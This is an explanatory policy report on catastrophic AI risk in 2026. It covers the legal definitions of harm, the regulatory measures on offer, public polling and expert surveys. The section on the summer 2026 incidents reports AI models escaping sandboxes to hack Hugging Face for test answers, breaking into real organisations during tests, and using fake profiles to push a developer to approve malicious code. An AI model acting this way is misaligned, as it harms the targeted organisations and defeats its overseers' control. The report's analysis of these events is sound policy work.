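# Policy consensus on catastrophic AI risk: which measures developers, governments and the public could all accept

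## The risks, the parties and what it means to accept a measure

Policy on catastrophic AI risk concerns the possibility that a highly capable AI system, or a person using one, causes harm on the scale of a major disaster. It is narrower than general AI policy, which also covers jobs, copyright, privacy and child safety. It deals with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the few companies that train them. During 2026 the heads of the leading companies, most American voters and members of both US parties all said that powerful AI needs safeguards, but they have not agreed on which ones.

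### What counts as catastrophic harm

In the United States the working definition comes from SB 53, a California law of September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, gives the wording. The harm has to reach a certain size: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model also has to contribute materially to it, in one of three ways:

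- by giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- by evading the control of its developer or user

This excludes many kinds of harm. Ten thousand small, separate frauds would not qualify, however large the total. Neither would harm from information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, or harm from lawful federal government activity, which presumably rules out most military use. But the law covers "foreseeable and material" risk, so a developer has to plan for a qualifying event before anyone is hurt.

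New York and Illinois copied California's definition. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally had its own harm term, but the amended version uses California's instead, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls that law's definition "virtually identical" to the other two.

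The developers' own proposals add one more risk. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) keeps California's definition of catastrophic risk but asks developers to test for biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that the capabilities that speed up drug discovery can also make dangerous viruses cheaper to develop, and that a model that finds software flaws in bulk is useful to someone attacking a hospital or a power grid. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developer's control and people struggle to stop it.

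Automated research differs from the other dangers on the list because faster research does not itself kill anyone. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems with little human involvement. Anthropic includes automated research because it could speed up or worsen the other three dangers. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls it potentially the most consequential frontier safety issue of the coming decade. California's three routes to catastrophe do not include it.

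According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the European Code of Practice requires developers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, which go well beyond the American definitions. Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control appear on all of these lists, so the parties disagree much less about the risks than about how to respond.

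### Developers, governments and the public

There are very few frontier developers. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to a company that uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies covered.

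Even this small group of developers has no common position, partly because they release their models in different ways. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the company can monitor how people use it, fix weaknesses and withdraw it. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, and once copies are in circulation the developer can do little about them. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would therefore come too late. Rules that rely on withdrawal favor companies that sell closed access, which is one reason to expect open-weight developers to resist them.

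Two open letters from July 2026 show the split. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, an issue of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter, covers both. More than 50 companies signed the first, which called open-weight models essential to American leadership in AI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, promoted it. Over a thousand employees of frontier companies signed the second, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Meanwhile, xAI, now part of SpaceX, was challenging California's AI transparency rules in court, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was arguing in the Wall Street Journal that it is dangerous to treat extreme concentration of power as the only safe path.

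Governments are no more united. In the United States, the states have passed the binding laws on frontier models. President Trump opposes federal legislation and prefers voluntary commitments. Both parties have bills in Congress, but none has a majority. Federal and state lawmakers also compete over who regulates frontier models, since Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one (pre-emption). State attorneys general can act without waiting for Congress. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. Abroad, the European Union has its own rules, Britain's AI Security Institute runs tests, and China is home to many of the best open-weight models, whose developers no American state can easily regulate.

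The public acts mainly through elections. It cannot negotiate or sign an agreement, so politicians and companies have to infer what it wants from polls, votes and sometimes protests. On July 18, 2026, Americans held 142 protests in 42 states against data centers, the buildings that house AI computing. Humans First, a conservative campaign group, coordinated them. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this opposition could turn into support for controls on the pace of AI. That may happen, but the complaints it lists about the buildings themselves are about electricity bills, noise, air pollution and water. Voters can want a data center moved without having a view on who should test a model for its usefulness in making biological weapons.

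### Nine measures, from mild to severe

The same measures recur across the laws, bills and company proposals. Here they stand in rising order of how much they take out of the developer's hands:

1. Publishing a safety framework: the developer sets out in public how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does when it finds them.
2. Incident reporting: the developer tells a government office about dangerous events within a fixed time, which is normally 15 days in California and 72 hours in Illinois.
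3. Whistleblower protection: the law forbids a company to punish employees who report serious dangers.
4. Independent evaluation: an outside body tests the developer's models or checks its safety practices.
5. Liability: courts make the developer pay for damage its systems cause, often because it breached a duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm.
6. Blocking authority: a government can stop or reverse the release or use of a particular model.
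7. Licensing: no one may release a model until a regulator has approved it.
8. Pacing: developers deliberately slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safeguards can keep up.
9. Prohibition: the law bans a class of AI systems outright.

The order is approximate. Liability leaves every decision with the company, yet one lost lawsuit could cost more than many years of audits. Pacing could be gentle if the companies agreed on it among themselves, but severe if a government imposed it. The difference between blocking and licensing matters more than it may seem, because a blocking power allows a model's release unless officials object, while licensing requires their approval first. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay every release under licensing but none under a blocking power.

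The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would complement the measures on the list. It would require developers to make sure they can throttle, suspend or fully shut down their systems. Blocking a model that is already in use requires this capability, whoever gets the power to order it.

### Three levels of acceptance

"Accepting" a measure can mean three different things. The weakest is stated support, such as a chief executive's speech, a policy paper, a senator's remark at a hearing, or an answer to a pollster. It requires little of the speaker, who can drop it without consequence.

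A signed pledge goes further, because others can quote the text back to whoever signed it. In late September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to stronger internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, but the White House announced no means of enforcing it. A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

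The strongest level is an enforceable duty, meaning that a regulator or court can punish a breach. In Illinois, the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company accepts such a duty when it backs a specific legal obligation that would bind it. Saying that "Congress should act" is only stated support. A legislature accepts a duty by passing it. Voters seldom get beyond the first level on their own unless a measure appears on a ballot.

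OpenAI's position on who controls the release of a model shows that a party can accept a measure at one level but not at another. Its blueprint states broad support for public control, holding that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards for AI. OpenAI would also accept a legal duty to submit its most capable models to CAISI for evaluation before release. But CAISI's role would be to recommend changes, "not to approve or block deployments", and if it missed its deadline the developer could release the model anyway.

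OpenAI has reasons for stopping there. It argues in the blueprint that a new institution needs time to build up expertise, and that several sources of evaluation are better than a single gatekeeper. Any company would also have a plainer reason: a duty to obey a regulator can block a launch, whereas endorsing public control does not. So it is defensible to say either that OpenAI supports government oversight or that it opposes it, but neither claim is much use without the measure and the level.

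### The incidents of summer 2026

For most politicians, loss of control was hypothetical until July 2026. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and tools, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its infrastructure. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The models were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, and no one had instructed them to attack anybody.

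The lapse in supervision did as much political damage as the break-in. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had found and cleaned up one escape but learned of the next only when Hugging Face disclosed it. METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups, later investigated. Around 700 AI agents took part in the attack, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026).

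Other disclosures came within weeks. Anthropic searched its records and found that its Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests, starting as early as April. A Meta model instructed to hack a fictitious company broke into a real one with the same name. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had created online profiles and used them to press a software developer, unsuccessfully, to approve malicious code.

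None of this came near California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Center for AI Safety judged that the damage appeared limited. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face intrusion was even a "critical safety incident" that SB 53 obliges a developer to report. Under that law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception of the developer counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and lawyers could dispute whether it does.

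Politicians acted before the legal questions were settled. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that in September Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies information for assessing its models. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot". In the same month, company heads called for development to slow, and then came the White House pledge.

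Both parties cite the incidents, but they have not agreed on a remedy. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, blamed poor monitoring of the tests, which better standards and outside checks might fix. At a hearing on September 30, Hawley argued that developers should be liable, saying "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Representative Ted Lieu cited the intrusion as a reason for the shutdown requirement, and his office pointed out that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest, with a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Senators at Hawley's hearing disagreed about whether any slowdown would give China the lead.

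## What voters say they want

Polls throughout 2026 found that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and under tighter control, although the size of the majority depends a good deal on the question. One of the most reliable surveys comes from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The center surveyed 2,140 adults on September 24–28 from a panel that NORC recruits at random, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults hold this view, while 8% think AI is developing too slowly. The share who think it is developing too fast is 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

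### Goals with broad support

About eight in ten adults in that survey called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About as many wanted the government to protect workers. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers on both. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competing with countries like China, and Democrats cared more about environmental harm.

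Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in the same week. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 91% think it important that the United States establish guardrails for AI, and 74% think it very important. It is hard to derive a policy from numbers this high, because a guardrail can be anything from a published safety framework to an outright ban, and hardly any politician or company opposes human control.

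Voters already had this concern in 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) cites YouGov polls from that year in which 82% of respondents preferred to slow AI development and 74% wanted policy to keep AI from reaching "superhuman capabilities". The polls covered the United States and Britain and came from two campaign groups, the AI Policy Institute and Miotti's own Control AI. Three years later, Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models.

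The break-ins of July 2026 seem to have changed these answers very little. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* found that 63% chose "too quickly" in February and 16% chose "not sure". Seven months later, AP-NORC put the "too quickly" share at 64%, though the comparison is rough because the two organizations worded the question differently. Quinnipiac offers a cleaner comparison because it asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share expecting more harm, now 53%, hardly moved. Opposition to a new data center in the respondent's own community did grow, from 65% in March to 72% in September, as Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports.

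Voters worry about extreme risks from AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Politico's September survey of over 2,000 adults, about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this share was 70% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% among Trump voters. Only 26% of respondents thought AI leaders' warnings about such risks were a marketing stunt.

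When Quinnipiac asked which danger concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Rules against AI-assisted bioweapons or hacking may therefore win public support more easily than rules against loss of control, even though the incidents that alarmed Congress involved loss of control. The question was very broad, though, and someone who answered "humans" may have been thinking of the military or of a government spying on its citizens.

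### Support for specific measures

Some pollsters have asked about measures that a legislature could pass. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), dated July 13, reports a survey of 1,690 adults with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll from June 10–11 in which voters chose between pairs of policies. Both came before the Hugging Face break-in became public. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a later survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette, conducted at the end of September.

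| Question | Result | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Require companies to publish safety-test results | 89% support | Verasight |
| Require independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% support | Verasight |
| Let the federal government block a risky system | 80% support | Verasight |
| Require independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% support, 9% oppose | Quinnipiac University Poll |
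| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | AI Policy Institute |
| Required review or voluntary review | 65% to 22% | AI Policy Institute |
| Government-led standards or company-led standards | 62% to 24% | AI Policy Institute |
| Mandatory standards or a ban on systems more powerful than today's | 66% to 21% | AI Policy Institute |
| Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | Mousicos |

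Support falls by only nine points, from 89% for independent review to 80% for the authority to block a release. OpenAI would let CAISI test its models but not stop their release, so four in five adults would go further than OpenAI does. The 89% figure calls for some caution because the question doesn't specify what happens when the reviewer finds a problem. Some respondents may have assumed that the government would then step in, while others may have wanted only a published report.

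The AI Policy Institute campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI, and its poll wording favors that approach. Its "no regulation" option placed all responsibility on AI users, while the alternative was presented as a way to prevent AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. Few people were likely to choose the first option, so the 78% to 8% result is weak evidence of what voters want.

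The institute's question about required or voluntary review is more useful, because both options have real supporters. The White House accord of September made review voluntary. Voters had said in June, by about three to one, that they preferred a requirement. Quinnipiac's 86% also refers to a requirement, but its interviews ended on September 27, two days before Trump announced the accord, so neither poll measures opinion of the accord itself. The institute also reports that partisan differences on its questions were negligible and that pre-emption of state AI laws had the least support of its proposals.

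Support for a ban is harder to judge. In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58% of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Yet only 21% chose the AI Policy Institute's ban when mandatory standards were the alternative. This is partly because the institute's ban was much broader, covering anything more powerful than today's systems. It is probably also because voters who dislike the idea of superintelligence may be satisfied with strict standards if someone offers them. Bryson Gillette had earlier polled 2,000 adults on this subject, in the autumn of 2025, for *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

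Support for a pause also seems to depend on the alternatives a poll offers. In Politico's September poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough to justify pausing development outright. Among Harris voters, 58% agreed and 28% preferred to keep building powerful AI for its benefits. Among Trump voters, the split was 44% to 40%. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who would accept a pause if the only alternative is to carry on seem to prefer a slowdown when a poll offers it. This matters to legislators because "77% want to slow or stop" and "30% want to stop" both accurately describe the same answers.

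### When the question names a cost

Every safeguard has downsides, and a poll that leaves them out will overstate support. The downside pollsters mention most often is delay, and mentioning it barely reduces the majority. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 81% in the same poll said that safety should come before innovation. But about two thirds of Americans already think AI is moving too fast. They would see a slower pace as a benefit, so these questions test their commitment to safeguards much less than they appear to.

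Concern about falling behind China makes some voters more likely to favor rapid AI development. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, about 19% of respondents initially preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After the pollsters asked them to consider the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, that share rose to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits on AI development. This is good evidence that concern about China changes opinion, because the same people answered the same question both times. But the test was one-sided, because the pollsters reminded respondents of the threat from China and apparently not of any danger from AI itself.

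How a question mentions China also matters. In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked voters to choose between careful AI development to manage potential risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that eight in ten chose care (Balara, 2025). The poll was sound, with a sample of 1,001 registered voters and a Democratic and a Republican firm directing it jointly (Fox News, 2025). But the question mentioned China only as a reason for speed, so a voter could choose care and still hope that America would stay ahead.

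In May 2026, a Politico poll asked voters to choose between making sure AI is safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of other Trump voters chose safety (*Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda*, 2026).

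Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes Politico's finding that 63% of respondents in the September poll saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, yet respondents were divided on whether it is acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Unless the division was very lopsided, some people must believe that AI might kill everyone and still object to slowing down. That position can be reasonable, because an American slowdown might not make anyone safer if China would build the same systems anyway, with less care.

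Change Research, a polling firm, found firmer support for safety. It surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026, and a majority wanted stricter rules even if those rules might give China the lead. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. A year earlier, the firm had also found a majority for keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. The result may differ from Politico's because Change Research asked about rules, while Politico asked about slowing down, and people can more easily imagine a well-regulated industry winning than a slower one. If so, arguments about China should reduce support for testing and standards less than support for slowing development. This is only a guess based on two differently worded polls.

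In a 2024 survey for the AI Policy Institute that TIME covered, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Only 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China. The first option offers voters both safety and an American lead, but it would work only if the United States could make other countries follow its safety rules, which is the point in dispute.

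China is also where the parties differ most. Pew Research Center (2026) found in late June that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought being the leader in AI was important. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% of all adults thought it important to stay ahead of China, but Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how they would rank this against safety. AP-NORC's poll gives some idea, since slightly under half of people called competing with China extremely or very important, and eight in ten said the same of human control.

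Most people have probably never had to weigh these things against each other before a pollster asked. A better test would be a deliberative poll, in which a random group of citizens hears the arguments on both sides and questions experts before answering. It could show whether a majority still supports mandatory standards after hearing a good case about their costs, and whether people still fear China after learning what a slowdown would involve.

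### Rules from whom?

Voters can want AI rules without trusting the people who write them. Three quarters of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Verasight found that 43% of adults think regulations drafted by the industry are designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% think they mainly protect the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published detailed proposals, and voters may be suspicious of these because of their source, even if they like the contents.

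Voters do not trust the government much more. A Fox News poll in early 2026 found that 63% of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share that has changed little since 2023. MAGA supporters were one of the few groups in which a majority, 57%, had confidence in it, though many of them also like the president's preference for not having a federal regulator.

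The polls disagree about which party voters trust more on AI:

- AP-NORC found 23% for the Democrats, 21% for the Republicans and 39% who trusted neither.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), from September 29, has the Democrats ahead by 42% to 29% among registered voters.
- Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a week earlier, also gives the Democrats a significant advantage.
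- Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll.

The Quinnipiac and AP-NORC results differ at least partly because of their answer options. Quinnipiac asked which party would do a better job and recorded "no difference" only when voters volunteered it, which 13% did. AP-NORC seems to have offered "neither", and three times as many people chose it. A party cannot count on a lead that depends so much on whether the poll offers "neither" as an option.

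### Why large majorities put little pressure on Congress

Legislators care about an issue's salience, the weight voters give it when deciding how to vote, at least as much as they care about the size of a majority. AI's salience is very low. In a survey of the issues voters consider most important, published in July, 2% ranked AI first and another 2% ranked it second (Puck, 2026). By comparison, 8% ranked crime first or second, and 6% ranked the environment first or second.

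A poll for a safety group had much the same result. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, founded the group to press for public control of AI after he ran for Congress and lost. The AI industry had campaigned against him. The group's pollsters questioned 1,502 registered voters in September. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half said AI was moving too fast, and that voters of both parties wanted the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide its future. But AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The low ranking hardly helps Bores's cause, so there is little reason to suspect that his group skewed the poll to produce it.

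Voters rate AI as far more important when a pollster asks about it alone. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters think it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Quinnipiac found that 71% of registered voters prefer candidates who support stricter guardrails. Neither question involved a trade-off, and the first also covered jobs, which many voters already care about. When voters have to weigh AI against the cost of living, very few treat it as a priority.

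Suppose a senator votes against an AI safety bill that 80% of the state supports. The senator loses only supporters who hear about the vote, remember it, and care about it more than about prices or immigration. If one voter in fifty puts AI first, that group is small, and some of them would never have voted for the senator anyway. But companies and campaign groups with money to spend notice every vote. The senator can safely ignore the 80% unless someone organizes them.

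In a close race, though, one voter in fifty is enough to change the result. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling*, 81% of voters in both competitive Senate states and toss-up House districts preferred guardrails, while 6% and 8% respectively preferred no regulation. Nearly all the voters who might switch over AI would therefore move toward a candidate who supports guardrails. But candidates of both parties can promise guardrails, and if they do, voters have no reason to switch over the issue.

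Low polarization has the same drawback. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed about 1,300 adults between June 16 and July 19, and found a much smaller partisan gap on AI than on immigration, inflation or the economy. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the center, said the public "is waiting to see what politicians will do" and that either party could gain by convincing voters it has the right approach. He may well be right, but politicians often wait to see what voters will punish, and if voters and politicians wait for each other, a consensus can last for years without producing a law.

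### Whether the midterms changed this

Candidates from both parties campaigned against the expansion of AI in the November 2026 midterms. Claims Journal attributes this to data centers and the fear of job losses. These issues, like the July protests, have little to do with catastrophic risk.

The Democrats won control of Congress, but AI probably had little to do with it. In Quinnipiac's last September poll, their 13-point lead on AI was no bigger than their lead on the cost of living and far smaller than their 24-point lead on health care. Only 34% of voters approved of Trump's job performance. In the New York Times/Siena poll, AI was the only encouraging result for Republicans, but they still lost.

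Politicians' positions have changed more clearly than voters'. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that over a few months, vague statements about doing something on AI turned into bill text. By early December Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals. All three would let the government block dangerous models and none would pre-empt stronger state laws, which matches the polls on both points. Voters may not be the main cause of the change, because the break-ins and the company heads' own warnings came in the same months.

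Some members of Congress now expect AI to matter more at the next election. Nathaniel Moran, the Republican behind the AI Kill Switch Act, has argued that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards if it wants to win in 2028. Lori Trahan, a Democrat with a frontier AI bill, has argued that her party cannot wait that long. Both wrote for a series in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. Transformer also commissioned a poll, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. A presidential candidate could make a slowdown a voting issue by taking a position that the opponent rejects. Midterm candidates had little reason to do this because guardrails were popular in both parties.

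## What experts think would work and what they think could pass

Most Americans favor independent review and mandatory safety standards, but a panel of specialists considered mandatory audits and standards among the least promising ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked the panel which measures were desirable and which were feasible. Experts in another survey, which dealt mainly with what would reduce the risk, rated independent audits highly. Much of the difference between the two expert surveys comes from the questions they used.

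### The RAND panel

Romanosky and colleagues did the study for RAND, a nonprofit research institute. In January and February 2025 they questioned 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy using the Delphi method, an anonymous survey that runs over several rounds. In each round, participants rate every item and give their reasons. They then see the others' ratings and reasons, and can change their own ratings. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to the most senior person on the panel. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), who used the same method for a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, add that repeating the rounds clears up disagreements that arise only because someone misunderstood a definition.

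Over three rounds, the RAND panel considered how well 11 categories of legal and policy measures could push developers toward behavior that reduces the risk of catastrophe. The panel thought most were of uncertain desirability and feasibility. It looked most favorably on incentives to find and disclose risks and on voluntary safety standards, and least favorably on mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors. Mandatory audits are independent evaluations required by law. Licensing and blocking authority probably come closest to the vaguer category of restrictions on actors.

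The two favorite measures can go ahead without Congress. A company can pay outsiders who find dangerous flaws in its models, and an industry body can write standards. Romanosky and colleagues also recommend legal safe harbors, which protect researchers from lawsuits when they probe a model in good faith. They warn, though, that the most promising approaches have limitations.

By the final round, the panel had become more skeptical about the feasibility of most categories. The doubters may have given better reasons, as can happen in a Delphi study, but the political situation also changed between rounds. Trump took office on January 20, 2025, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes his administration's sharp turn from Biden's concern with AI safety to winning a race against China. Experts therefore had more reason in late February than in early January to doubt that federal regulation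 was feasible.

The panel was also small. Three members make up an eighth of it, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order of the categories, which could shift if a few members changed their minds.

### Effectiveness and feasibility

Audits did much better in a 2024 survey about systemic risks, meaning harms that spread widely through society. The researchers collected 27 mitigations from the literature and asked specialists how well each would work. Three of them won over 60% agreement in all four areas of risk that the survey covered:

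- safety incident reports and the sharing of security information
- third-party audits of a model before its release
- risk assessments before release

The specialists also put together the combinations of measures they would prefer, and these three appeared most often.

An expert could agree with both surveys without contradiction because the surveys assessed feasibility differently. The 2024 specialists judged whether a developer or auditor could carry out a measure (technical feasibility). The RAND panel also had to consider whether anyone would adopt it (political feasibility). Effectiveness is how much a measure would reduce the risk if companies complied with it. Audits can be effective and technically feasible even if a law requiring them has no chance of passing Congress.

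Suppose, for illustration, that mandatory audits would cut the risk of catastrophe by 30% but have a 10% chance of becoming law, while a voluntary disclosure scheme would cut it by 5% and has an 80% chance of adoption. The expected reductions are 3% for audits and 4% for disclosure, so an adviser who takes the odds as given should recommend disclosure. Feasibility ratings are least useful to the people with the most influence over whether a measure is adopted, such as a Senate leader or the head of a big AI company, because they can change the odds. If their support raised the chance of an audit law to 20%, the expected reduction from audits would be 6%, more than disclosure offers.

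The two groups of experts largely agree on disclosure. Incident reports were among the favorites in 2024, and the RAND panel liked incentives to disclose risks. They disagree about audits, and politics probably isn't the only reason, because the RAND panel also doubted whether audits were desirable.

One likely reason is that there are too few qualified auditors. The Institute for Security and Technology's annotated copy of OpenAI's blueprint notes that the evaluation methods, the metrics for loss of control and the pool of certified assessors do not exist yet and will take years to build. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* adds that outside auditors need data and computing power that private companies largely control. If a law required audits next year, companies might be certified by people who had no real means of finding the danger. This is a good reason to build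 up the auditing profession first, but a weak reason never to require audits. The annotations also warn that if Congress displaces state AI laws before the new system works, neither will be in force for a while.

A better study could show how much of the disagreement is political. RAND already has a three-round Delphi method for rating policies and identifying consensus on their effectiveness and implementability. If one panel used it to rate the 27 mitigations both as voluntary practices and as legal duties, the results would show whether experts doubt that audits work or only that a law requiring them could pass.

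### Doubts about voluntary measures

European experts were also pessimistic about feasibility, but they did not share the RAND panel's preference for voluntary standards. In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues surveyed 29 experts, mostly policymakers, academics and think-tank staff, for *Governing rapid technological change* (2025). They used a Policy Delphi, a variant that maps disagreements instead of seeking consensus. Of those who answered, 86% thought robust global AI governance by the end of the decade was desirable, but only 28% thought it was likely. About half wanted severe restrictions on ever larger models for safety reasons, and 9% expected them in the next few years. Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between what experts want and what they expect a "desirability-probability gap".

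Of the European experts, 80% disagreed that the European Union should keep relying on industry self-regulation. One respondent said developers in Britain had not provided the early access for testing that they had promised. Only one of the 19 people in that round came from industry, so the 80% figure needs some caution. The European experts were also working with the AI Act, a binding law, while the RAND panel had to imagine a comparable American law, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

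Some American analysts have similar doubts. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expects voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the federal government to prove insufficient as transparency becomes more costly. This is a serious problem for the measures the RAND panel liked best. A company can easily disclose a minor flaw but has a strong reason to keep quiet about one that would delay its most important product. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* is more hopeful about what business and civil society can do under existing law, though it also looks for ways their efforts could reinforce public policy.

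Another reason not to judge measures by their chance of passing is that a legislature can pass an audit requirement without funding its enforcement. In the European panel, 84% said that giving enforcement authorities enough resources was important for keeping AI regulation effective as the technology changes, more than said so of any other factor.

### When a company should have to act

Every measure needs a rule about which models it covers and what result should trigger it. Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts about such rules in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). They invited 379 people, mainly from an expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished.

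A threshold can be based on the computing power used to train a model, on what the model can do given its safeguards, or on the probability and severity of harm. A red line is stricter because it marks a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They agreed most that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56), and they also agreed that thresholds should be enforceable (1.46). They disagreed most with letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), and less strongly with letting governments set them alone (−0.42).

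The experts also agreed that a company should disclose when one of its models crosses a capability threshold, and they wanted outsiders to be able to check this. They disagreed about what else the company should do, and whether it should pause development was one of the most divisive questions in the survey.

Computing power divided them even more. It is easy to measure and verify, which is why lawmakers like it, but it is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to train capable models with less of it. Private-sector respondents were particularly unenthusiastic:

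| Statement | Private sector | Other respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Use computing power to identify systems that need further scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Set separate thresholds for open models | −0.42 | 0.52 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |

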